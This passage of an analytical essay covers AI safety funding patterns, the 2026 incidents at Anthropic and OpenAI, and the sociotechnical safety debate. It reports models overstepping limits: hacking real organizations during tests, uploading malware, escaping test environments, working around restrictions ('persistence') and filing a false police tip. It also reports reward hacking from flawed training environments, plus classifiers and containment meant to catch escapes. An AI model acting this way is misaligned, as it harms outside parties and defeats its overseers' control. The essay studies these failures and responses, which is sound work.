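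*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts Ahmed and colleagues' picture of a close community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, but faults their paper for setting no minimum standards for research. That seems a little unfair, since the paper set out to describe a culture. A reader on LessWrong complained that they couldn't find the main takeaway in the introduction. I think a bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison with AI ethics, which Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine in depth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that nobody has done an equivalent study of that field. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences, mentors and funders, so the paper can't show that the safety community is unusually closed.

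### Did the money come before the papers?

If funding directs attention, papers should follow grants by a year or two, because new researchers need time to do the work. The historical dataset of AI safety allows a rough check because its compiler also counted preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review.

| Year | Interpretability papers | All AI safety papers | Governance grants, in millions |
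|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | No figure | $1.5 |
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | $3.6 |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | $10.3 |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | $18.4 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | No figure |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | No figure |

Governance seems to fit the claim. Funding grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and the compiler found that it ran ahead of publications. In 2019 Open Philanthropy also committed $55 million over five years to start a policy center at Georgetown University. However, people who work on governance often write policy reports and law review articles, which a search of preprints would miss, so some of the missing papers may have appeared there.

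Interpretability seems to contradict the claim. The number of papers grew 19-fold in five years, with only about $1 million in recorded grants. Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers per recorded grant dollar as the field average, though this ratio compares totals and doesn't show whether the grants or the papers came first. Interpretability also grew no faster than its field. Between 2021 and 2025, papers on interpretability increased between nine- and tenfold, while papers on all AI safety topics increased almost 11-fold. It remains unclear why the recorded grants are so small.

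One reason is how the compiler classified the grants. Between 2021 and 2023, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund gave Redwood Research about $32 million, which the dataset lists under AI control. But Redwood set out its control agenda only in 2023, and in 2022 it published a method called causal scrubbing, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify as interpretability. If a third of the $32 million paid for interpretability, recorded interpretability grants would rise from $1 million to almost $12 million, and the 37-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. It would also be less clear that money for control arrived before papers.

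Company spending is a bigger omission. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts safety and reliability papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Companies produced the equivalent of 255 papers and universities 438, which puts the companies' share of the combined total at about 37 percent. Companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and consistently gave policy and governance low priority.

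Grant lists don't include the salaries that paid for those 255 papers. If a company employs ten interpretability researchers at $500,000 each, it spends $5 million a year, about five times what the dataset lists for interpretability in all years combined. Companies can also make research cheaper for others. In 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for examining the internals of its open models that a student could use to write an interpretability paper without a grant.

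The missing spending could therefore explain the contrast between the two subjects even if money had the same effect on research in both. Companies pay for interpretability research, so its papers seem to have no funding. They pay for little governance research, so philanthropic grants make up more of the total and are easier to see. The most extreme case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 with no itemized grants, while AI companies were using the method to train their commercial chatbots.

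Corporate money may also influence researchers who never receive any. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) matched about 49,800 AI papers to their funders, with some errors. Papers funded by big technology companies made up a declining share of those at the top conferences, but their influence on what other researchers cited kept growing. The funding could be directing researchers' attention, but the companies may also have funded better research or released more useful tools with it.

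The number of interpretability papers had been increasing for years before Goodfire raised its $150 million round from investors, which fits the tractability account.

### Motives and unwritten papers

A paper on interpretability does not show why a doctoral student chose the subject. The student may have chosen it because it is interesting, because a supervisor works on it, or because Anthropic hires people who know it. Cost may matter too. Transformer notes that less than a decade ago a university lab could afford to train a language model. Examining the inside of an existing model is much cheaper than training a large new one, so some academics may have chosen interpretability because their equipment allowed it.

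A paper's acknowledgments show who funded it but not whether the money affected the choice of topic. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh and Roytburg and Miller all studied the boundaries of AI safety. The first pair received their main support from Schmidt Sciences, while the second had no outside funding. Interviews would reveal more about people's motives. A talk announcement from Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, mentions a second project by Ahmed and colleagues on how alignment researchers work.

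A stronger test would compare applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed one. If the winners then published much more on the funder's topic, the grant probably influenced what they studied. If both groups published about equally on it, the funder had mainly picked people who were already committed. Funders would have to share application scores and the names of rejected applicants, which few would want to publish.

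Research that never became a paper is even harder to study. Suppose a sociologist wants to know how an AI company handles safety warnings, but the company refuses access and the project ends. A database of papers would look the same as if nobody had been interested in the subject. This probably affects organizational research more than technical research, because engineers can download open models, while sociologists need a company's permission to observe its meetings.

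Some papers may also go unwritten because researchers expect a rejection. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of the journal issue that included Ahmed and colleagues' paper argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. Computer science conferences publish little such criticism, which fits the editors' argument, but the same would be true if critics preferred to publish elsewhere, as Ahmed and colleagues did. Records of papers that conferences rejected could help separate the two explanations, though they would leave out anyone who never submitted one.

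## Responses to AI incidents in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of their own models' misbehavior, giving sociologists a rare view of how AI companies decide what went wrong. The companies named causes, listed remedies and in some cases said which staff did the work. Regulators and campaigners then treated some of the same events as possible breaches of the law. From these accounts and responses, we can roughly check whether the remedies matched the descriptions of the problems.

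### Break-ins during security tests

To test whether a model could help criminals, companies ask it to hack fictional targets, often without its usual safeguards against hacking. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the computer systems of three real organizations during such tests. An outside partner had built the test environment, which should have been sealed but was connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search traced all the cases to tests built by the same partner. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

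Reports differed on why Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's explanation that it and its partner had misunderstood each other, an organizational fault. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automated entry in a register of AI incidents, called the event a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. The Next Web emphasized that the models' instructions had wrongly described the test as a simulation without internet access.

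Anthropic gave a fuller answer a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It blamed a failure of operational security and two model faults. The models seemed to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

There is decent evidence that the models were at fault as well as the test. In September, Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. It had also taken unauthorized actions in a UK AI Security Institute test that deliberately gave it internet access. A properly sealed environment would have prevented the July break-ins but left these tendencies in place. In the models' favor, Anthropic found that they never strayed from their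 assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop.

Anthropic's remedies addressed both technical and organizational faults. It paused cybersecurity tests and built a classifier that automatically detects and blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its testing partners to commit to rules, such as confirming before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access and first having the model try to break out under close supervision. These rules are an organizational remedy, but the people who carry them out are probably mostly engineers.

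Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Anthropic had started the effort in early April, months before it discovered the break-ins, and most teams had met the criteria by early summer. Its reason was that its models had become more capable and more attractive to attackers. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of work by 150 of them costs nearly $19 million. In this effort, Anthropic largely overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the failure happened.

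Anthropic's account of its training describes another organizational problem. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks in practice environments, and a badly built environment can reward cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid automated warnings as false alarms. NASA's managers had similarly waived a launch constraint repeatedly while trying to stay on schedule. In April, Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of its environments for problems.

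Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to find out how much such environments matter. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models behaved much better. The experiment supports a technical diagnosis, since the training caused the behavior. But it doesn't explain how flawed environments got into real training runs, which happened partly because people were working too fast to catch them. Anthropic now requires environments to meet a common specification and is making it harder for reviewers to dismiss a warning.

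### A false tip to the police

On October 9, Anthropic reported some milder incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). For example, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had reached data that websites had put behind a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

The best-known case happened on July 18. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later.

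The incident had separate faults that called for different remedies.

| What went wrong | Anthropic's response | Kind of remedy | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude submitted a false tip | Changes to training | Technical | AI researchers |
| A test agent could use live websites | No live internet in internal evaluations | Technical | Engineers who build the tests |
| The police heard nothing for 81 days | A review of past activity, notices to agencies and more frequent public reports | Organizational | Reviewers and policy staff |

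Anthropic paid for all of this, apart from the time the police spent searching their records for a tip they hadn't known about.

Anthropic said that most of the behaviors it reported were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That label suggests a problem with the model's training, but it does not fit the police tip very well. Claude had been asked to perform tasks on random webpages and does not appear to have worked around anything. Whoever designed the task could have foreseen that random webpages would include forms that somebody reads. The model was also at fault, because a person with ordinary judgment would still have refused to invent a murder tip.

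The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) says Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet good enough for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. As well as training its agents, the company will keep live internet access off until it is confident that it can control them. This restriction works whatever the reason for the agents' behavior, but it may make tests less realistic.

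Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the police were angry about the tip and complained that Anthropic had not informed them for months. Better training would not fix the delay. The company could set itself a deadline for notifying people affected by its models, or a legislature could impose one. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the law's definition mainly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a tip marked as spam probably would not count. Even if it did, the law would not require the company to tell the police department.

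### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in August after an unreleased model escaped from a test environment and was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also shifting resources toward safety. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company prioritized moving safety and alignment research to more secure environments, while many other jobs stayed on hold.

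The new safeguards combined software with rules for staff. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. Fortune (2026) reported that the system should alert safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The teams must pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the concern is a false alarm.

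Computing power is OpenAI's main expense for its safety controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that they require 20 percent more computing during development, and cites a spokesperson as saying that customers would not pay for it directly. For a training run with $500 million of computing, that would add $100 million, which would not appear in a grant database.

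OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it treats a full safety case as a long-term aim because new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models improve. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating rules and investigations of past incidents.

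By November 18, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training ran without live internet access. A central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before its public release.

Stopping a run in 35 seconds is impressive engineering, but the August rules allowed up to an hour between detecting a problem and pausing the run, so the mechanical part would take about 1 percent of that time. The system can stop a job automatically if it detects an internet connection. In less obvious cases, safety depends on whether a tired employee is willing to halt an expensive run without being sure that anything is wrong. That employee might get little credit for it, just as few people would have praised an engineer who stopped a shuttle launch that would have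 gone well.

It is also unclear how many new jobs these measures create. OpenAI uses its own strongest models to keep testing the containment, work that in the 1970s would have gone to the experts the Pentagon hired to break into its computers. Safety cases may create more jobs for people because someone has to write them and someone else should challenge them. They would be a weaker check if the same research team did both.

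OpenAI has since described the problem as one of competition between companies. On December 1, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarized a company post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, which said that OpenAI's pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. They proposed requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability, but left the exact thresholds open. Writing such rules would be governance work. OpenAI also has a self-interested reason to make the proposal, since it would place on rivals burdens that OpenAI has already begun to bear, though this is no reason to think the proposal wrong.

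### Different causes, similar remedies

Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic gives a little evidence about how labels affect responses, though nobody can rerun the incidents with different labels. OpenAI's model escaped through an unknown software flaw, so its first problem was technical. Anthropic first explained its break-ins as a misunderstanding with a partner. Both companies paused work, isolated their test environments, built classifiers and later cut off live internet access. If the first description had determined the remedy, their responses should have differed considerably.

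The main difference between the two companies' responses is that Anthropic wrote rules for outside testers, as its description of the problem would suggest. The overlap in the rest of their responses fits reverse causation, in which the staff a company already has influence how it labels a problem, because both companies employ many engineers and few specialists in organizations. It fits equally well with the companies choosing fixes that were easy to make, since disconnecting a computer from the internet reliably keeps a model off it. The companies also copied each other. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the July review in which Anthropic found its own break-ins, and led Anthropic to strengthen its test environments against deliberate escapes.

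These cases are also a poor sample of AI failures. They became known because companies searched their records and published what they found, so a company that never looked would appear safer. The companies wrote the first accounts themselves and could choose what to emphasize. Anthropic, for example, said that its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, which happened in a partner's environment. In the same post, it admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of defense and had not monitored outside tests well enough. It planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

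### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Calling an incident a legal problem changes which evidence matters. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, including a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. If a model broke into a server, an engineer would want to know why, but an FTC lawyer would also have to ask what the company had told its customers about safety.

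Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida did in June. They alleged that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press, they also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI defends its protections for younger users. The cases should create work for lawyers, and for psychologists and doctors as expert witnesses.

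In November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and uses company leaders' warnings about danger to humanity as evidence. A win would stop some technical work, but courts don't usually halt an industry under consumer law.

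The European Commission may open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think a research exemption covers the tests in which models escaped. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Act and SB 53, covers models it has released but only some of the risks from models it uses internally. Many of the year's most alarming incidents involved models that had not yet been released, for which the legal duties are least clear.

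| Action | Legally binding? | Work it is likely to create |
|---|---|---|
| FTC subpoenas and demands for testimony | Yes, unless a company successfully challenges them | Lawyers collect documents and prepare executives to testify |
| State suits against OpenAI | OpenAI must respond, and a court could order changes | Litigation and expert evidence on harm to users |
| Public Citizen's suit | The companies must respond, and a court could limit development | Litigation on both sides |
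| European investigations, if they open | Yes, where the AI Act applies | Regulators, compliance lawyers and engineers who can explain the tests |
| White House Accord | No | Internal safety staff and outside auditors |

Little of this money has to go to safety. A subpoena guarantees work for lawyers, but it creates work for engineers only if the company changes its product. Anthropic has warned investors that the FTC investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

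Legal pressure could also make companies less open, as it did when lawyers told data breach investigators not to write full reports. Anthropic's published incident reports are useful to safety researchers, but also to anyone preparing a case against the company. However, both companies were still publishing details after the FTC confirmed its subpoenas, so legal pressure had not stopped disclosure.

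### The White House Accord

The Trump administration mostly treated the problem as organizational. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It is voluntary and asks companies for internal controls, internal and external audits, and board supervision (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

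Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as an instruction to "police yourselves". The companies choose and pay the people who check them. Still, an auditor might catch faults like those in the July incidents, which included a misunderstanding with a partner and monitoring that overlooked outside tests. A safety team would also need more authority than OpenAI's Superalignment team had.

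On December 3, the six companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled the standards they are supposed to check. The companies also set January dates for board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, December 6, 2026).

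Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", so missing a deadline does not in itself break the law. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Even without that change, a company that advertised an audit it never had could face FTC action, because the FTC often treats a broken public promise as deception.

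So far the accord fits the three-step account fairly well. The government described AI safety as a matter of controls and oversight, and companies then agreed to hire people to provide them. The summer's incidents and the threat of regulation probably mattered at least as much as the wording. Who the companies hire should be better evidence of the wording's effect, because accountants already use the terms "internal controls" and "external audit". If accounting firms get most of the work, the wording will have helped a profession that had little to do with AI safety, whereas if the companies hire the security firms and model testers they already know, it will have brought more money to the same people.

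## The dispute over sociotechnical approaches to AI safety

After the incidents of 2026, AI companies relied mostly on engineers to prevent more of them. Some researchers see the same reliance on engineers across AI safety. They want a sociotechnical approach, which treats people, organizations and technology as one system when studying or preventing harm. They argue that safety is a property of whole systems, and that because AI safety research works mainly on models, the field misdirects its money and expertise.

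### Why a reliable model can still be unsafe

The critics' idea of safety comes from the discipline of system safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on it to distinguish safety from reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its designers intended. Face recognition can be very reliable and still do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. An AI weather forecast is sometimes wrong, yet aviation can use it safely because fresh measurements correct it and pilots train for sudden weather changes.

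Kroll and colleagues add that accidents can happen when no component has failed. They cite Chernobyl, where the operators insisted they had followed safety procedures and investigators found no broken part. However, the reactor's control rods had a dangerous design flaw, so the accident was partly an engineering problem.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for this pattern in AI by comparing several categories from a well-known 2016 list of technical safety problems with real cases.

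In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the car's operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check afterward how operators had behaved, but they rarely did. The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and blamed the company's safety culture for several contributing factors. Raji and Dobbe wrongly say that the board gave Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause, but the board's findings still support their main point, since better vision software would not have made the managers check on operators.

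Their Tesla case fits the argument less well. In May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have braked but had come to rely on the system too much. The National Transportation Safety Board also found that Autopilot's monitoring of drivers through the steering wheel did not keep them engaged. A better monitor would be a technical remedy for a problem of human behavior.

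In Raji and Dobbe's medical case, a Houston cancer center spent $62 million over five years on an IBM Watson tool for recommending treatments. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles. A new drug changed lung cancer treatment after a trial that included only four lung cancer patients, and Watson could not adapt. The program ended in failure without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on a real patient, though that caution also kept patients safe.

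A few chosen cases can't show how often organizations are to blame. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) uses a much larger sample, 1,331 AI incidents involving children. It separates technical failures, such as invented answers, from sociotechnical ones, such as misuse, bad incentives and weak disclosure. Even a perfect count of causes would not settle where to spend money, because technical work can reduce some sociotechnical failures. For example, training a model to refuse can reduce misuse.

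### From a definition to a budget

Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts produced in January 2025. The report defined a system as AI models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters. Dobbe objects that this definition leaves out the people who use the system, and so draws attention away from remedies such as training requirements, working procedures and bans. The EU's code of practice was similarly drafted in separate working groups for technical and non-technical measures, which makes it harder to design a remedy that combines them.

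This is the first of the three steps, from a label to a preferred remedy, but Dobbe offers no evidence that the definition changed anyone's mind. The International AI Safety Report also discussed competitive pressure and the information that companies keep from governments. It identified a need for system safety approaches, although Dobbe notes that its executive summary and recommendations left out that need.

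In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, warned that companies and governments were setting research priorities around an inadequate technical agenda. They pointed to Britain's £100 million taskforce and to companies investing in AI safety while cutting their trust and safety teams. After a workshop that Lazar helped organize, Stanford Ethics in Society reported his view that the best hope is to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

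Kroll and colleagues go further and say openly that their argument is "about jurisdiction". They object that governments and journalists ask the developers of a technology to solve the social problems it causes, while experts on accidents and organizations get less attention. They explain this partly by the fact that technical work produces numbers, such as the AUC ("area under the curve") in their title. A filter for harmful requests with an AUC of 0.95 will rank a random harmful request as more dangerous than a random harmless one 95 percent of the time. A funder can easily compare two filters this way, but no equivalent score exists for whether executives will delay a product when the filter fails.

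Critics have professional interests too. Dobbe runs a university laboratory that develops system safety methods for AI. *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), from Data & Society, a research institute with many social scientists, includes among its ten recommended readings a policy brief that urges governments to use humanities and social science expertise in hiring and procurement. Like Tyndall's campaign for physicists, this proposal could bring jobs to the people arguing for it. That fits reverse causation about as well as the engineers' preference for engineering does, but having an interest doesn't make either group wrong.

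Governments have already adopted some of the critics' language. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* notes that the US government's main framework for managing AI risk calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical", and that Britain's AI Safety Institute promised to build "sociotechnical infrastructure" when it introduced itself. Yet the British institute mainly hired technical researchers to test models. As with NSF's cybersecurity program, officials adopted the broader description without an obvious change in who got the work.

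### Problems that good management can't solve

In Dobbe's example, a weather forecast is safe to use because pilots can notice and correct its mistakes. That protection weakens if a model hides its mistakes or acts faster than people can check. When Anthropic edited a test to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still attacked. Good managers could have kept the model off the internet, but making it behave better would have required someone who knew how to train it.

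Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because general-purpose models are so flexible and hard to understand. Where lives are at stake, Dobbe would often avoid the problem by using simpler systems. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but it would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026 unless companies had stopped building general-purpose agents, because the break-ins happened during the companies' own tests.

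Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when it concerns inventions that don't exist yet. The break-ins make that position harder to defend, because the models' own tendencies contributed to them. But the break-ins also support the rest of the critics' case, because the models got internet access through a misunderstanding between two organizations.

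Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is joining Harvard as a professor of public policy, thinks that most AI disasters will have boring causes. In June 2026, Casper gave the podcaster Shapira three examples from the previous year or so:

- OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users to a dangerous degree.
- xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler.
- Grok undressed people in photographs without their consent.

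Casper said that by the end of 2023, researchers had understood the relevant problems well enough to prevent all three. For every catastrophe caused by a responsible developer's honest mistake, Casper expects 10 or 100 from people who ignored good practice or meant to do harm.

The examples are good evidence about 2025, but the ratio is a guess. As models become more capable, they may fail in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent, and a record of past incidents can't show how common those failures will be.

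Casper's history of image generators is a stronger argument. In April 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 with filtered training data, blocks on certain requests and bans for users who broke the rules. Casper has found no sign that any online community regularly used it for fake pornography of real people. In August, another developer openly released Stable Diffusion, a similar model trained on data that included pornography, and anyone could modify it. OpenAI's precautions protected its own product but couldn't protect the public from another company's model. Yet Casper, who spends about half of his time on governance, spends much of the rest on safeguards that are hard to remove from open models, which would be a technical remedy for this problem.

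### Turning criticism into a project

Even a funder who agrees with the critics may not know what to pay for, and could reasonably reject a vague proposal to change a company's culture. Kroll and colleagues warn that a company can't simply install a safety culture. Appointing an official critic does little if everyone treats the criticism as a formality. They also admit that there is little research on whether documenting AI systems, one of the most popular organizational remedies, improves safety.

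The critics do have some more specific methods. Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for analyzing accidents and preventing them. It treats a system as a hierarchy in which people and machines control one another and receive feedback. Applied to the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, it would go roughly like this:

1. Name the loss. Detectives waste time on a false tip, or act on it.
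2. Map the control. Anthropic's staff give the agent a task, the agent acts on websites, and its transcripts tell the staff what happened.
3. Look for any action or signal that is missing, wrong or late. Nothing stopped the agent from submitting the form, and the police heard nothing for 81 days.
4. Redesign the system so that the danger can't arise, or add controls that end it. The agent could practice on copies of websites, and staff could have a deadline for telling anyone it affects.

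The analysis leads to both technical and organizational remedies without anyone having to label the problem first. It also has an end date and a written result, so a foundation could fund it like any other project. It may not work as well for AI as for aircraft, because a model learns much of its behavior from data instead of following a specification. An analyst can also miss a danger that isn't on the map.

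Google and other software companies use "site reliability engineering" to keep their services running, which includes an organizational rule that limits failures to a set amount. A team might promise that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the team delays new features. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but they have to explain why afterward. According to Kroll and colleagues, the rule works because executives commit to it before they are under pressure to launch something. Executives also have more reason to accept such a rule when a failure loses their own company money than when an outsider would suffer the harm.

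Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) try to turn the wider argument into research topics in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. They say the camps have clashed over priorities but want many of the same outcomes. The group includes technical safety researchers such as Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger as well as the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, which is some evidence that the dispute isn't simply between engineers and everyone else.

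### Do safety researchers neglect governance?

Casper argued in a 2025 essay that AI safety is an endless institutional struggle, comparable to preventing nuclear war. Nuclear weapons still endanger the world even though engineers can make a warhead do exactly what its owner wants. Casper wrote that the safety community should prioritize government capacity, transparency and disaster preparation, and that its focus on alignment partly reflects its members' technical training.

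Alignment researchers replied that they already believed much of this. One said that practically every colleague who came to mind talked about governance and competition between companies. Casper answered that large parts of the community, including most people working on interpretability and deception, act as if a technical solution would be enough. The critic pointed out that this was circular, because it defined the community as the people doing technical work.

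The same critic compared alignment to the high-security laboratories where biologists handle dangerous viruses. Some scientists work on them in less secure laboratories, but that doesn't make inventing the secure ones a waste of time. Some people have to develop the method and others have to get it adopted. Another reply was that AI much more capable than people could help solve today's coordination problems, so the institutional struggle might not be endless. That depends on people keeping control of such AI, which is what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

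McAleese roughly estimates that almost half of the field's staff were in non-technical jobs by 2025, which supports the researchers' view. But Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to technical research. People can sincerely think governance is central while most of the money goes to other work.

Krueger (2023) accepts much of what both sides say. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a short talk to other safety researchers, Krueger said that safety is not purely a technical problem, partly because it is expensive and the benefits go to everyone. Krueger imagined a company that could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, but the company's owners would bear almost none of it.

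Krueger also thinks that partial success can be dangerous. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful, but a somewhat better one is useful enough to sell and still not trustworthy. He wanted to direct more technical research toward supporting governance rather than stop it. That might mean building tools that let an inspector check how a company trained its model. He also said that AI ethics researchers had relevant expertise and that hardly anyone in his own community understood them well. On this view, a lawyer who wants to regulate AI companies has a reason to want more engineers, provided that they work on research that supports governance.

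### What the next million buys

The critics argue from the importance of organizations to where money should go, but where it should go also depends on tractability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say people should judge each effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, and for a funder those merits include what a grant would achieve.

Suppose AI companies' habit of ignoring warnings causes $900 million of harm a year, and a known fault in their models causes $300 million. A funder has $1 million to spend on one of these two problems.

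| | Ignored warnings | Known model fault |
|---|---|---|
| Harm each year | $900 million | $300 million |
| Harm a successful project would prevent | 2%, or $18 million | 2%, or $6 million |
| Chance that the next $1 million succeeds | 5% | 50% |
| Expected harm prevented | $0.9 million | $3 million |

Although the organizational problem is three times as important, the technical project is more than three times as good a use of the next million. A funder could therefore fully accept the critics' account of the cause and still fund the technical project. The ranking would change once the best technical projects had funding. If the next one had less than a 15 percent chance of success, its expected benefit would be below $0.9 million and the organizational project would be the better choice.

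The critics can reply that the 5 percent chance of success is low because hardly anyone has paid to find out what works. Suppose that $5 million of trials inside companies could raise it to 25 percent. Each later organizational project would then prevent $4.5 million of harm, $1.5 million more than a technical one, for a gain of $45 million over 30 projects. Spending the $5 million on technical projects instead would prevent $15 million of harm, so the trials are worth paying for if they have more than a one-in-three chance of working.

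A funder who looks only at the next grant would never run those trials. A bias toward technical work could therefore last even if each decision looked sensible and nobody was confused by a label. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have estimated the real ones. Critics who want to redirect funding would help their case more by testing an organizational remedy than by adding another example of organizational failure.

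### When agents do the technical research

The cost of technical work is already falling. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten familiar problems, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score combined several tests and was zero unless the method improved the results on all of them.

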